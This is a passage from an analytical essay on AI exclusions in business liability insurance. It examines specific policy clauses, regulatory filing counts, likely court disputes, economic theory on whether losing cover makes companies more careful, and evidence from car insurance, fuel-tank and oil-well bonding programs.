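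A lawsuit may also contain several allegations, and an insurer may have to defend the whole suit if any part of it is potentially covered, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. So if the worker also alleges that the contractor gave him a frayed harness, the insurer may still have to pay for the contractor's lawyers. For a company that expects to win in court or settle cheaply, the exclusion would then cost much less than its wording suggests.

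### Two claims, clause by clause

As a second example, suppose a roofing company publishes an AI-written article on its website that falsely says a competitor has lost its licence, and the competitor sues for $300,000 for defamation. The AI wrote the harmful sentence, so the causal link is much stronger than in the scaffold case. But if an employee had invented the story and used AI only to correct his grammar, the competitor would have suffered the same harm without the AI, and the company would have a good argument for cover.

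The outcome depends on both the clause and the policy it is in. The table's entries for errors-and-omissions policies apply if an engineer designed the scaffold and a marketing agency wrote the article, both with a chatbot's help.

| Clause | Injured worker | Defamed competitor |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47, in the company's general liability policy | Probably no cover | No cover |
| CG 40 48, in the same policy | Cover remains | No cover |
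| CG 35 08, in a separate policy for products and finished work | Probably no cover, if the injury came from finished work | No effect, since this policy doesn't pay for defamation |
| Berkley's clause, in an errors-and-omissions policy | Probably no cover for the engineer | No cover for the agency |
| "In any way involving", in an errors-and-omissions policy | No cover for the engineer | No cover for the agency |

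Berkley's clause can also appear in directors' and fiduciary policies, but neither would normally pay for a collapsed scaffold or a libellous article.

For a company that builds things, CG 40 48 is far milder than CG 40 47 because it leaves every physical injury covered. The worker is worst off if the contractor has CG 40 47 and the engineer has Berkley's clause. He could then sue both and find that neither is insured for the accident. His own employer's workers' compensation would pay his medical bills and part of his wages, but any further compensation would have to come from the two firms' own assets.

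### A filing is not a policy

American states regulate insurance separately, so an ordinary insurer that wants to use a new clause generally has to file it with each state's regulator, and in some states it must wait for approval. These filings are a public record, and most of what anyone knows about the spread of AI exclusions comes from them.

The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that in the autumn of 2025 the Financial Times found filings by AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims over generative AI were likely to increase, but it told the Financial Times that it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. It apparently wanted the option in case claims rose.

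By April 2026, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had also filed AI exclusions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). On April 23, the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, a figure that both CSIS and PYMNTS repeat. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Some of the remaining requests may have been withdrawn or still under review rather than refused. News coverage since July does not seem to name any state that has refused a request.

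The largest count comes from Trades Coverage, which stands to gain if contractors worry about their policies. It found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were already in force. About 97 percent of the records concerned policies that contractors and small businesses commonly carry, such as general liability and umbrella cover (which adds to the limits of other policies). Filings peaked at 413 in February 2026.

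These numbers count filing records, which makes the exclusions sound more widespread than they are. An insurer that files an exclusion for three kinds of policy in 40 states would presumably produce 120 records, so 34 such insurers could account for the entire total. A record in force only means that the insurer may attach the clause, which it might have done for 100,000 customers or for none. The headline about "thousands of CGL policies" (CGL stands for commercial general liability) mistakes the 2,369 filing records for policies.

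Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, makes the same distinction in an interview reported in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026): "Just because it's filed doesn't mean that it's been implemented." But she also says that most companies have lost protection they assumed they had, often without notice. She may be right, but filing records can't establish it. Many states also require insurers to tell customers when a renewal reduces their cover, though customers don't always read these notices.

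Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write ISO's forms, had no figure for how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Before the forms took effect, a co-founder of Testudo had predicted to the Big "I" that 95 percent of insurers would use them immediately. Testudo sells cover to companies that lose it through these exclusions, so he had an incentive to predict rapid adoption.

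Filings could also understate the spread. Surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that ordinary insurers decline, generally don't need state approval for their wording, and the Big "I" reports that some of them already exclude AI. Exclusions also take time to reach policyholders, because insurers usually add them when a policy renews. A company that renewed its annual policy in December 2025 would normally not receive one of ISO's forms before December 2026.

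Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to adopt some kind of AI exclusion quickly in most lines of cover. But she also thinks aggressive exclusions could make their policies harder to sell, and that some insurers will charge extra for the risk instead. Customers can also negotiate, and Shumaker suggests asking insurers to make exceptions where AI was merely a tool and to keep paying defence costs. A hospital with a good broker might get such terms, but a bakery will probably have to accept the standard clause or look for another insurer.

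Some insurers offer partial cover for AI risks. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb agreed to cover certain AI incidents but not events that could affect many customers at once. Such an exclusion would protect Chubb if a model that many of them use failed. The Australian insurer QBE added cover for fines under the European Union's AI Act, capped at 2.5 percent of the policy's limit. A customer with a $10 million policy would get at most $250,000 towards a fine.

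### What the 55-by-26 study measured

Leung and colleagues' study pairs 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items. Six of the items are exclusions or groups of exclusions, and the rest are 14 products that cover AI explicitly and six older kinds of policy. For each of the 1,430 pairings, three people separately judged whether the item covered the threat, excluded it, was ambiguous about it, or took no public position. They used language models to find sources and check consistency, and settled disagreements by discussion, choosing the more cautious answer when doubt remained.

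For 969 of the pairings, about two-thirds, they found no public position, so their headline percentages describe only the remaining third.

The results for individual exclusions are more informative than the totals:

| Exclusion | Threats it excludes, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | 39 |
| Exclusions for architects' and engineers' errors-and-omissions policies | 33 |
| ISO's generative AI forms | 3 |
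| Filings by AIG, Great American and several others | 3 |

Leung and colleagues counted only the threats that ISO's published words directly capture, and they expect the forms to exclude much more in practice. For example, a broad reading of "arising out of" could apply to an injury caused by a hacked AI agent. The thirteenfold gap between the counts for Berkley's clause and ISO's forms therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much narrower the forms are. The figure for AIG and the others is low because little of their wording is public.

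The study required much less evidence for coverage than for exclusions. It accepted marketing pages as evidence that a product covers AI, but when the only evidence for an exclusion was a single press report, the coders recorded the threat as silent. Both rules make insurers look more willing to cover AI than they may be. If ISO's forms excluded as many threats as Berkley's clause does, and the study had left the entries for those threats blank, the excluded share would rise from 19.7 to about 26 percent.

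The six older kinds of policy also don't include commercial general liability, the most common business policy. The study therefore has no entry for that policy as it stood before insurers added exclusions, even though much of the silent coverage in this dispute is supposed to be in that version.

Two of its findings depend less on these choices. Even with marketing pages counted as evidence, no product explicitly covered losses from employees using AI tools that their company hasn't approved, and none explicitly covered AI washing. If an exclusion removes cover for either, companies have no obvious place to buy it back.

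### Arguments waiting for a court

McMullin said in July that no leading case yet showed how courts would interpret AI exclusions, and in December Lyons described the disputes over coverage as yet to come. McMullin expects the first disputes to involve errors-and-omissions and directors' policies, where lawsuits over AI are already common. Until a court rules, insurers and customers have to guess from how courts have treated other exclusions.

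Policyholders have some good arguments. American courts usually interpret an ambiguous exclusion against the insurer that wrote it, and how much words such as "responses" cover is debatable. ProgramBusiness notes that courts have also held that an exclusion must not make a policy illusory by removing the basic protection the customer paid for. An advertising agency that writes everything with AI's help could argue that Berkley's clause leaves it with almost no errors-and-omissions cover. Insurers can answer that the customer agreed to the clause and that the policy still pays for mistakes unrelated to AI, but this answer gets weaker as people do fewer tasks without AI.

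Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, raises a related objection: AI will often be impossible to "unbundle" from the other causes of a loss. Nick Studer, who runs its risk business, told analysts this, according to Insurance Journal's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Marsh works for the companies that buy insurance, so it has reason to oppose exclusions, but the scaffold case supports its point, because a court settling that claim would have to decide what the foreman would have done without the chatbot.

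The new clauses could even help customers with old policies, because insurers would have little need to exclude generative AI if general liability policies had never covered it. PropertyCasualty360's analysis describes the forms as clarifying that ISO's policies never contemplated such losses, but it also warns that attaching one will generally reduce coverage. A company sued over something its chatbot wrote in 2025 could quote the warning to argue that its old policy covered the claim, and its insurer could quote the clarification to argue that it didn't.

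Some British insurers are trying to avoid this argument. In October 2026, Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported that they were replacing implied AI cover with affirmative wording across major commercial policies, while American insurers remained focused on exclusions. For instance, a professional indemnity policy might state that it covers negligent advice whether or not AI helped to write it. The change is too recent and limited to call a national practice. But if the engineer in the scaffold case had such a policy, nobody would need to work out how much the chatbot contributed before the worker got paid, and the engineer's insurer would have a reason to ask how she checks the chatbot's figures.

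## Does losing cover make a company more careful?

A company that loses its insurance for AI mistakes has to pay for them itself, which gives it a reason to prevent them. But that reason is strong only if the company knows about the exclusion, expects courts to hold it liable and has enough money to pay. An exclusion also adds little incentive if the insurer was already charging careless customers more.

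### The incentive to prevent harm

Riedenstein, who argued for exclusions in December 2025, expects companies to weigh AI's benefits against its risks again if insurers stop paying for its errors. So far most have decided that the benefits are larger, and they have put AI into customer service, marketing and finance despite years of complaints about those errors. She notes that business advisers have already responded to the prospect of exclusions by telling companies to keep people in control of high-impact decisions, list the AI systems they use and have outsiders test their models. She doesn't report that any company took the advice, but these are the precautions her argument predicts.

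Suppose a payments company uses an AI agent to move its clients' money. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that the agent makes a mistake that costs the clients $100 million. The company could cut that chance to 2 percent by spending $2 million a year on staff to approve every large transfer. The expected harm would fall from $5 million a year to $2 million, so the safeguard is worth having because it prevents $3 million of expected harm for $2 million. Whether the company pays for it depends on how much of that $3 million the company itself would save.

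| The company | Expected yearly saving from the safeguard | Does it pay $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully insured, at a premium that ignores precautions | $0 | No |
| Uninsured, and able to pay $100 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, with $30 million in assets | $0.9 million | No |
| Uninsured and able to pay, but held liable only half the time | $1.5 million | No |
| Fully insured, at a premium that tracks its risk | $3 million | Yes |
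| Uninsured, but unaware of the exclusion | $0, as far as it knows | No |

Riedenstein's argument works well for a rich company that used to have full cover at a flat premium. The insurer would have paid the $100 million, so the safeguard saved the company nothing. After the exclusion, the $2 million safeguard saves it $3 million.

A company with $30 million in assets can't lose more than that. Supervising the agent would cut the risk by three percentage points and so lower the company's expected loss by $0.9 million. That is less than supervision costs, so the company leaves the agent unsupervised. It would need about $67 million in assets before supervision paid for itself.

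Weak liability has a similar effect. The clients may be unable to prove that the company was at fault, or their contracts may limit what it owes them. If the company expects to pay only half the time, the safeguard saves it $1.5 million, which is less than the $2 million it costs. The company would have to expect to pay at least two-thirds of the time for the safeguard to be worth buying. Riedenstein reports that the European Commission withdrew its AI Liability Directive, which was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. That weakens her argument in Europe, because an exclusion shifts a loss back to a company only if the company is liable for it.

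If an insurer can check whether people approve the large transfers, it could charge the company $5 million a year without that safeguard and $2 million with it, before adding its own expenses. The safeguard then saves the company $3 million a year, the same as it would save a rich uninsured company, and clients get paid if the agent still makes the mistake. Excluding AI from this policy would gain nothing, and a company with only $30 million would then drop the safeguard.

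A company that hasn't read its exclusion behaves as if it were still insured. Conversely, a company with silent coverage may act as if it were only partly insured, because it doubts that the policy would pay. If a rich company thinks there's a 50% chance its policy would cover the mistake, it expects the safeguard to save it $1.5 million, which isn't enough to justify the safeguard. An exclusion removes the doubt and raises the expected saving to $3 million.

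All these companies care only about averages. A company that feared bankruptcy might pay for the safeguard even if the average saving were somewhat below $2 million.

### How much the old policy was paying

In the example the insurer would pay the whole $100 million, but many policies have limits far below that. Suppose the rich company had only $10 million of cover at a flat premium. It would pay the other $90 million itself, so it would already have bought the safeguard, which would save it $2.7 million a year. An exclusion would change its decision only if the policy's limit had been above about $33 million.

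For the company with $30 million in assets, a $10 million policy doesn't change the incentive to be careful. If the agent makes the mistake, the insurer pays $10 million, the clients are still owed $90 million, and the company loses everything it has. With an exclusion, the company also loses everything, and the only difference is that the clients collect $30 million instead of $40 million. The same is true whenever the harm exceeds the company's assets and insurance combined.

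An exclusion increases a company's care most when the old policy would have covered nearly all of a loss that the company can afford to pay itself. A bank whose chatbot promises the wrong interest rate to a few thousand customers fits that description much better than a small firm whose AI could cause a disaster.

Companies also suffer losses that liability insurance doesn't cover, such as lost clients. If the payments company expected a mistake to drive away clients worth $70 million to it, the safeguard would save it $2.1 million a year in lost business alone. It would therefore hire the people to approve transfers even with full cover at a flat premium. An exclusion would give it another reason to hire them but wouldn't change its decision.

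### A company that can't pay

The economist Steven Shavell, of Harvard Law School, worked out much of this theory. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) considers people who can make an accident less likely through effort. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. He takes no care if he has very little, and more as his assets grow.

That result assumes strict liability, under which people pay for any accident they cause. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires, and Shavell finds that this gives people with modest assets a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose courts regard human approval of large transfers as reasonable care. A payments company with that safeguard then owes nothing when its agent makes a mistake, so the safeguard removes the whole 5 percent risk of paying rather than three percentage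 points of it. The company will buy the safeguard if it has more than $40 million, compared with $67 million under strict liability. A company with $30 million still won't, because it would save only $1.5 million. It isn't yet clear what courts will consider reasonable care with AI, so companies can't be sure that any given safeguard will protect them.

Shavell also explains why companies with few assets are unlikely to replace the cover they lose. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of liability insurance, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have to bear. Below a certain level of assets, even somebody who dislikes risk will not buy insurance. Without the safeguard, the payments company with $30 million faces an expected loss of $1.5 million a year, but an insurer would have to charge it at least $5 million for full cover. The company had this cover anyway when its general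 policy included AI by accident, but once an exclusion removes it, the company has little reason to buy it back unless a client or a regulator insists.

Whether insurance makes people more or less careful depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's model, if an insurer can observe care at low cost, it bases its price on that care, and customers who buy full cover take the right amount. If it can't, they will generally take too little. He expects insurers to do better with safety equipment, which they can inspect, than with behaviour, such as how well a power company trains the operators of a nuclear plant. By that reasoning, an insurer could fairly easily confirm that a payments company has staff who approve transfers, but would find it harder to check whether they read what they approve.

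Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, uses an example to show how compulsory insurance changes the incentive to take care. An uninsured person with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm gains $100 by reducing the chance of it by a tenth of a percentage point. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover and the insurer can see how careful he is, the same precaution takes $500 off his premium. If the insurer can't see how careful he is, insurance weakens his incentive, because the insurer will pay part of any judgment and the premium leaves him with less to lose. If he pays $10,000 for cover, he has at most $90,000 left at stake.

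The theory therefore favours exclusions over silent cover as far as care is concerned, because removing silent cover either strengthens the customer's incentive to be careful or leaves it unchanged. It doesn't favour exclusions over cover from an insurer that checks how careful the customer is. Care also isn't the only thing that matters. As Cohen and Dehejia point out, an earlier paper by Shavell showed that liability insurance can benefit society even though it creates moral hazard, because it also relieves people of risk.

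### When an insurer does better than a lawsuit

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' combined efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. His employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance. Besides prices, conditions and inspections, these efforts include funding safety research and refusing to pay customers who broke the policy's terms.

Trout begins with an ideal company that pays for all the harm it causes and chooses the right amount of care. He then considers why a real company might fall short. It may have too few assets, expect a government bailout, be rushing to beat a competitor, or be run by people too confident to think about rare disasters. Insurance can correct some of these problems, but it also adds moral hazard, so the result depends on which effect is larger.

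If the payments company is rich and uninsured, it already saves the full $3 million by installing the safeguard. Insurance with a premium that tracks risk would preserve that incentive but couldn't increase it, and a flat premium would remove it. If the company has only $30 million, its incentive without insurance is just $0.9 million. A flat premium would remove that too, but a premium that tracks risk would raise it by $2.1 million, to the full $3 million. Exclusions therefore work worst on poorer companies, whose incentives insurers could improve most.

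According to Trout, how much insurers achieve depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the market. He finds the least room for improvement with small risks and with products that hurt the people who buy them, because those customers can take their business elsewhere. This suggests that losing an insurer's oversight would matter little for a shop's chatbot that annoys customers, but more for a delivery robot that might run over a pedestrian, who has no business to take away from the company.

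Trout also argues that insurers can reduce risk even when they can't tell careful customers from careless ones. A premium based only on a company's size and AI use still rises as the company uses more AI. Suppose the payments company with $30 million earns $3 million a year from its agent and has no safeguard. Uninsured, it expects to lose $1.5 million a year to the agent's mistakes, so it keeps the agent running, even though the expected harm to clients is $5 million a year. If it had to buy cover and the insurer charged every such company $5 million a year, it would switch the agent off.

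This is a good argument for charging for AI risk, even if the pricing is crude. It doesn't support silent coverage, which is unpriced. It also fails if the company can decline to buy the insurance, as Shavell would expect it to.

### Drivers who had to buy insurance

There don't seem to be any studies yet of how companies behave after losing AI cover. Economists have studied other changes in who pays for harm, but the results are mixed.

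American states made car insurance compulsory at different times, 22 of them by 1975 and 45 by 1997. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used the difference in timing to test whether insurance makes drivers less careful. They looked at drivers who bought insurance because a new law required it, rather than comparing all insured drivers with uninsured ones, because those two groups differ in other ways. Their data covered 1970 to 1998, and for this test they left out states and years with no-fault laws, which were often adopted alongside compulsory insurance.

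Compulsory car insurance laws reduced the share of drivers without insurance by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 percent. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each one-point drop in that share increased traffic deaths by about 2 percent. If that is right, people take less care when an insurer will pay, and an exclusion should make them more careful.

But the estimate is less reliable than it looks. When Cohen and Dehejia directly compared deaths before and after the laws, they found slightly fewer deaths over the whole period and slightly more within a four-year window around the change, and neither result was statistically significant. They suggest that some drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law, which would have offset some of the deaths caused by the newly insured. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If the 1 percent of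 drivers who bought insurance had previously caused 1 percent of deaths, they would have had to become three times as dangerous to raise the total by 2 percent. The change needed would be smaller if these drivers were already unusually dangerous, as Cohen and Dehejia think they may have been, but it would still be large.

They also studied no-fault laws, under which a driver's own insurer pays for his injuries and his right to sue the other driver is limited. They estimated that these limits raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent, although earlier studies had disagreed about the effect. An AI company without insurance can likewise avoid the cost of its mistakes if the people it harms can't sue, and an insurance exclusion doesn't change that.

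Drivers risk their lives as well as their money, so if insurance makes even them less careful, it might have a bigger effect on a company that risks only money. But a driver knows whether he is insured, and he does the driving himself. In a company, the engineer who sets up an AI agent may never have seen the insurance policy, and the manager who bought the policy may not know that the agent exists. Someone has to connect the policy to the agent before an exclusion can affect how anyone uses AI.

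### Leaking fuel tanks

The best evidence for insurers comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, with at least $1 million of cover per incident. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that provided this cover for a small fee, typically about $100 per tank per year. The fee was the same for a new fibreglass tank and a rusting steel one, and fuel taxes paid most of the funds' costs.

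By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states before and after the change.

Private insurers charged very different premiums for different tanks. One large insurer's 2004 rates ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved a station owner more than $5,300 in premiums, in today's money, and cost only about $3,000 extra. In 1997, two insurers quoted $3,800 and $5,610 a year for a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975, and a third refused to insure it.

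| Leaks per 100 sites per year | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to replace or upgrade old tanks, but they fell most in Michigan. Michigan didn't close more sites than its neighbours did, so closures can't explain its larger drop. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch to private insurance prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

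The estimate depends on the method of comparison. Yin and colleagues subtracted Illinois's fall in leaks per 100 sites from Michigan's. But Michigan had more leaks to begin with, so an equal percentage decline would have produced a larger drop there. If its leaks had declined by the same percentage as Illinois's, Michigan would have had about 3.5 per 100 sites in the later period instead of 2.56. Over roughly 26,000 sites and eight years, that difference comes to about 2,000 leaks prevented, which is still a large effect.

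The study is evidence about changing how insurance is priced, not about losing it. Michigan's station owners lost cheap public cover, but federal law required them to replace it, so they went from a flat premium to one that tracked their risk. In the payments example, this is the change from a fully insured company that doesn't buy the safeguard to one that does. An AI exclusion would be more like Michigan closing its fund and letting owners go without insurance. That might have gone badly. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that the threat of fines after a leak does too little to make small firms careful, because those firms can declare bankruptcy instead of paying.

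The lesson for AI is that an insurer that charges for risk can do better than one that doesn't, if it knows what to charge for. A tank's age and material are on record, don't change from month to month, and strongly affect whether it leaks. An insurer can record which AI model a company uses, but that is much less useful for predicting how often the company's agent will make a costly mistake.

### Small oil producers in Texas

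When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner should plug it with cement to keep it from polluting groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars and earns nothing, so an owner with little money may prefer to walk away. In 2001 and 2002, Texas failed to collect 68 percent of the penalties it had imposed on oil and gas companies, most often because the companies had gone out of business and had no assets.

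A 2001 Texas law required every oil and gas producer to post a bond, a sum the state could claim if the producer left an environmental mess. Nearly all producers with bonds bought them from insurers. Insurers typically charged between 1 and 2.5 percent of the bond each year, but could charge more than 10 or 15 percent to producers they considered risky. A $25,000 bond, which was enough for a producer with up to ten wells, cost $500 a year at 2 percent and $3,750 at 15 percent.

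Each company had to comply at its next annual licence renewal, and the renewal dates depended on when the company had first applied. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, therefore compared companies that had to comply in early 2002 with similar ones whose renewals came just before. About 6 percent of producers left the business immediately. Those that left were mostly small and were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut their oil production by about 4 percent on average, while the largest 20 percent didn't change theirs. The number of companies abandoning unplugged wells fell sharply, and so did blowouts and breaches of water-protection rules.

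The effect on safety appeared where Shavell's theory predicts. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, which could already afford to pay for the damage they caused. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production that small firms gave up. So safety improved partly because some careless companies closed and better ones took over their work, not only because careless companies became more careful.

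These small producers are the strongest evidence against relying on exclusions. Before 2002, most of them had no bond, so they were much like an uninsured company with few assets. They weren't careful, even though nobody else would pay for the damage they caused. They improved or left the business when the state made them find an insurer willing to bond them.

An AI exclusion moves a small company in the opposite direction, from having an insurer to not having one. But the exclusion won't necessarily undo the kind of improvement Texas saw, because the bond issuers there charged riskier companies more, and insurers with silent AI coverage haven't done that. An insurer that pays the state on a bond also tries to get its money back from the producer. The producer therefore has more to lose, so a bond creates less moral hazard than an ordinary liability policy would. The Texas evidence that small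 companies can behave badly without an insurer doesn't establish that every kind of insurance would make them behave well.

Many of the companies that get AI exclusions will be small, judging by the filings that Trades Coverage counted. But whether a small company is judgment-proof depends on how much harm it might do. A bakery with $200,000 in the bank can pay for a $5,000 mistake by its ordering chatbot, so an exclusion would give its owner a good reason to check the chatbot's answers. But a firm of three engineers with the same savings, using AI to design scaffolding, could do far more damage than it could pay for.

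### Selling the risk to somebody poorer

Large companies can respond to liability by selling the assets that create it, which makes nobody safer. Oil producers, for example, often sell old wells to smaller firms. Boomhower, Sarah Armitage and Catherine Hausman later followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023 for *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (NBER, 2026). About 8 percent of the wells changed hands in a typical year, and the cheaper ones changed hands more often. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that hadn't been sold. Wells sold to small firms were especially unlikely to be plugged.

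Some of these sales make sense for other reasons, since a small firm with low costs may be able to keep a low-producing well running longer. But a sale can also let a rich company hand the cost of plugging to a buyer that will go bankrupt before paying it.

A company with an AI exclusion might try something similar. The payments company could pay a contractor with $500,000 in assets to run the agent, and arrange for the contractor to be the one that clients sue. The safeguard would then save the contractor at most $15,000 a year, so the contractor wouldn't spend $2 million on it. Courts can refuse to accept this arrangement, much as the tribunal in the Moffatt case refused to treat Air Canada's chatbot as a separate legal entity. Clients can also protect themselves by dealing only with contractors that can show they have insurance for AI mistakes.

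## Would exclusions keep companies from using AI, and would that make AI safer?

Clients who hire only insured contractors protect themselves, but they also shut out contractors whose insurers exclude AI. If enough clients, lenders and public bodies ask for proof of AI cover, exclusions could keep some companies from using AI at all. There is little evidence of this so far. The effect on harm would depend on which companies stopped using AI and what they used instead.

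### How missing cover can stop a project

Suppose a ten-person firm sells hospitals a service that uses AI to write discharge letters, which tell patients what medicines to take at home. A hospital will sign only if the firm carries $5 million of errors-and-omissions insurance. CSIS calls it "utterly routine" for business customers to refuse suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant cover. Public bodies often set similar conditions for bidders, and the manager of a public hospital may have no power to waive them for a small firm.

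Now the firm's insurer adds Berkley's clause, which removes cover for nearly any claim involving AI. The firm still has a $5 million errors-and-omissions policy. The certificate it shows the hospital will normally list the policy's type and limit but not every exclusion, so the hospital may sign anyway. The exclusion blocks the sale only if the hospital asks whether the policy covers AI, in which case the firm would have to change insurer, buy separate AI cover or go back to having people write the letters.

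Lenders can make similar demands. Trout and colleagues point out that financiers won't lease aircraft to airlines without adequate insurance, and that electric utilities refused to invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their possible losses. A bank might refuse to lend to the letter-writing firm because a claim from one badly injured patient could leave it unable to repay. But most businesses can start using a chatbot for a monthly fee, without the financing an airline needs for its aircraft.

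Directors may hesitate to approve AI projects because their own money is at risk. When shareholders sue over a failed AI project, the company normally pays the directors' legal costs and claims them back from its directors-and-officers insurer. If the company is bankrupt, the insurer pays those costs directly, but an AI exclusion could leave the directors to pay them themselves. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, by Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh, describes a worst case in which one insurer refuses to pay the customer harmed by the AI and another refuses to pay for the shareholder suit that follows. Two of the three are lawyers at Hunton, which advises policyholders, and the third is a broker, so all of them could gain work from worried boards. They also say that directors are likely to overlook these exclusions, in which case the exclusions wouldn't deter them from approving a project.

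### Oil tankers and chatbots

CSIS argues that an uninsurable activity is close to a prohibited one, and gives oil tankers as an example. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for most tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so the tankers couldn't unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. CSIS warns that in the worst case a lack of insurance could bring the spread of AI to "a screeching halt".

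The tanker comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ports required insurance, whereas a retailer can switch on a chatbot without showing anyone a policy. Companies also take many risks that they can't insure, such as launching a product that nobody buys. The comparison fits the letter-writing firm better, because its hospital customers can require insurance as the ports did, but this works only if they ask about AI.

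Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed bodies to verify AI systems, paid for the CSIS paper, which recommends such bodies. The paper does report a serious objection from Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law, who argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would "prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They noted that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS answers that its proposals would bring that market years sooner. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon companies will be able to insure AI.

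The most precise estimate of the cost of waiting is from AIUC, which sells AI insurance and calculates that a lack of cover could cost the United States about $200 billion of output over a decade, according to Trout and colleagues. AIUC began with an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI would raise American output by up to 5.4 percent in ten years, which AIUC puts at about $2 trillion. It then reduced that gain by about a tenth, based on the gap between two scores for how ready American institutions are to use AI. AIUC assumed that insurance affects adoption by roughly that much, and didn't test whether companies that lose cover use less AI.

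### What the surveys asked

Two survey results often cited in this debate don't show that a lack of insurance has slowed anyone's use of AI. Trout and colleagues report that some 60 percent of business leaders have deliberately slowed their use of AI, and call it "no coincidence" that over 90 percent want insurance for it. The two figures come from different surveys of different people.

According to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026), 60 percent of the chief executives surveyed by BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, had slowed AI projects over "potential errors and malfunctions". They might have done the same with full insurance, since insurance doesn't bring back customers who leave after a chatbot misleads them. Nearly all of them also expected AI agents to bring measurable returns in 2026.

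The 90 percent figure comes from a survey by Jia and colleagues, which the Geneva Association, a group of insurance chief executives, commissioned in February 2025. They questioned 600 buyers of business insurance, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents qualified only if their organisation already used generative AI, so the sample would not have included a company that had avoided AI because it couldn't get insurance for it.

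The survey also asked what made generative AI hard to introduce. The most common answers were a shortage of skilled staff (36.5 percent) and problems with data (34.2 percent). Lack of insurance wasn't on the list of answers, so these results don't show whether it was an obstacle.

People may also say they want insurance but not pay for it. Over two-thirds of the respondents said they would pay at least 10 percent more for cover that included generative AI, but Jia and colleagues call this result "surprisingly high" and treat it with caution. *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reports that Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance broker CRC Specialty, thinks businesses recognise the risk but may not buy cover until they see real losses. His doubts are more believable because brokers have an incentive to talk up demand.

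One finding does help the CSIS argument. More than 60 percent of the medium and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed their policies already covered generative AI. Some may have gone ahead with AI partly because they thought an insurer would pay for its mistakes, and might reconsider if they learned otherwise.

### Why adoption may not slow much

The lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that insurers don't have to use the exclusions they have filed, and that in July 2026 they were still deciding what to exclude and from which policies. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market split on AI coverage, with no clear standard. A company that dislikes its new exclusion can therefore look for an insurer that hasn't added one. Fehling and colleagues recommend asking the insurer to remove the clause or switching insurers. They considered AI exclusions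 "relatively easy to bypass" because the exclusions weren't yet standard. Bypassing them will get harder if most insurers adopt ISO's forms.

Many companies also won't react to the exclusions because they don't know about them. Lucas (2026) says in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most brokers' clients haven't checked whether they have cover for AI. The article is tagged with the name of Testudo, which sells such cover. This lack of awareness keeps adoption up, but it could leave people harmed by these companies without compensation.

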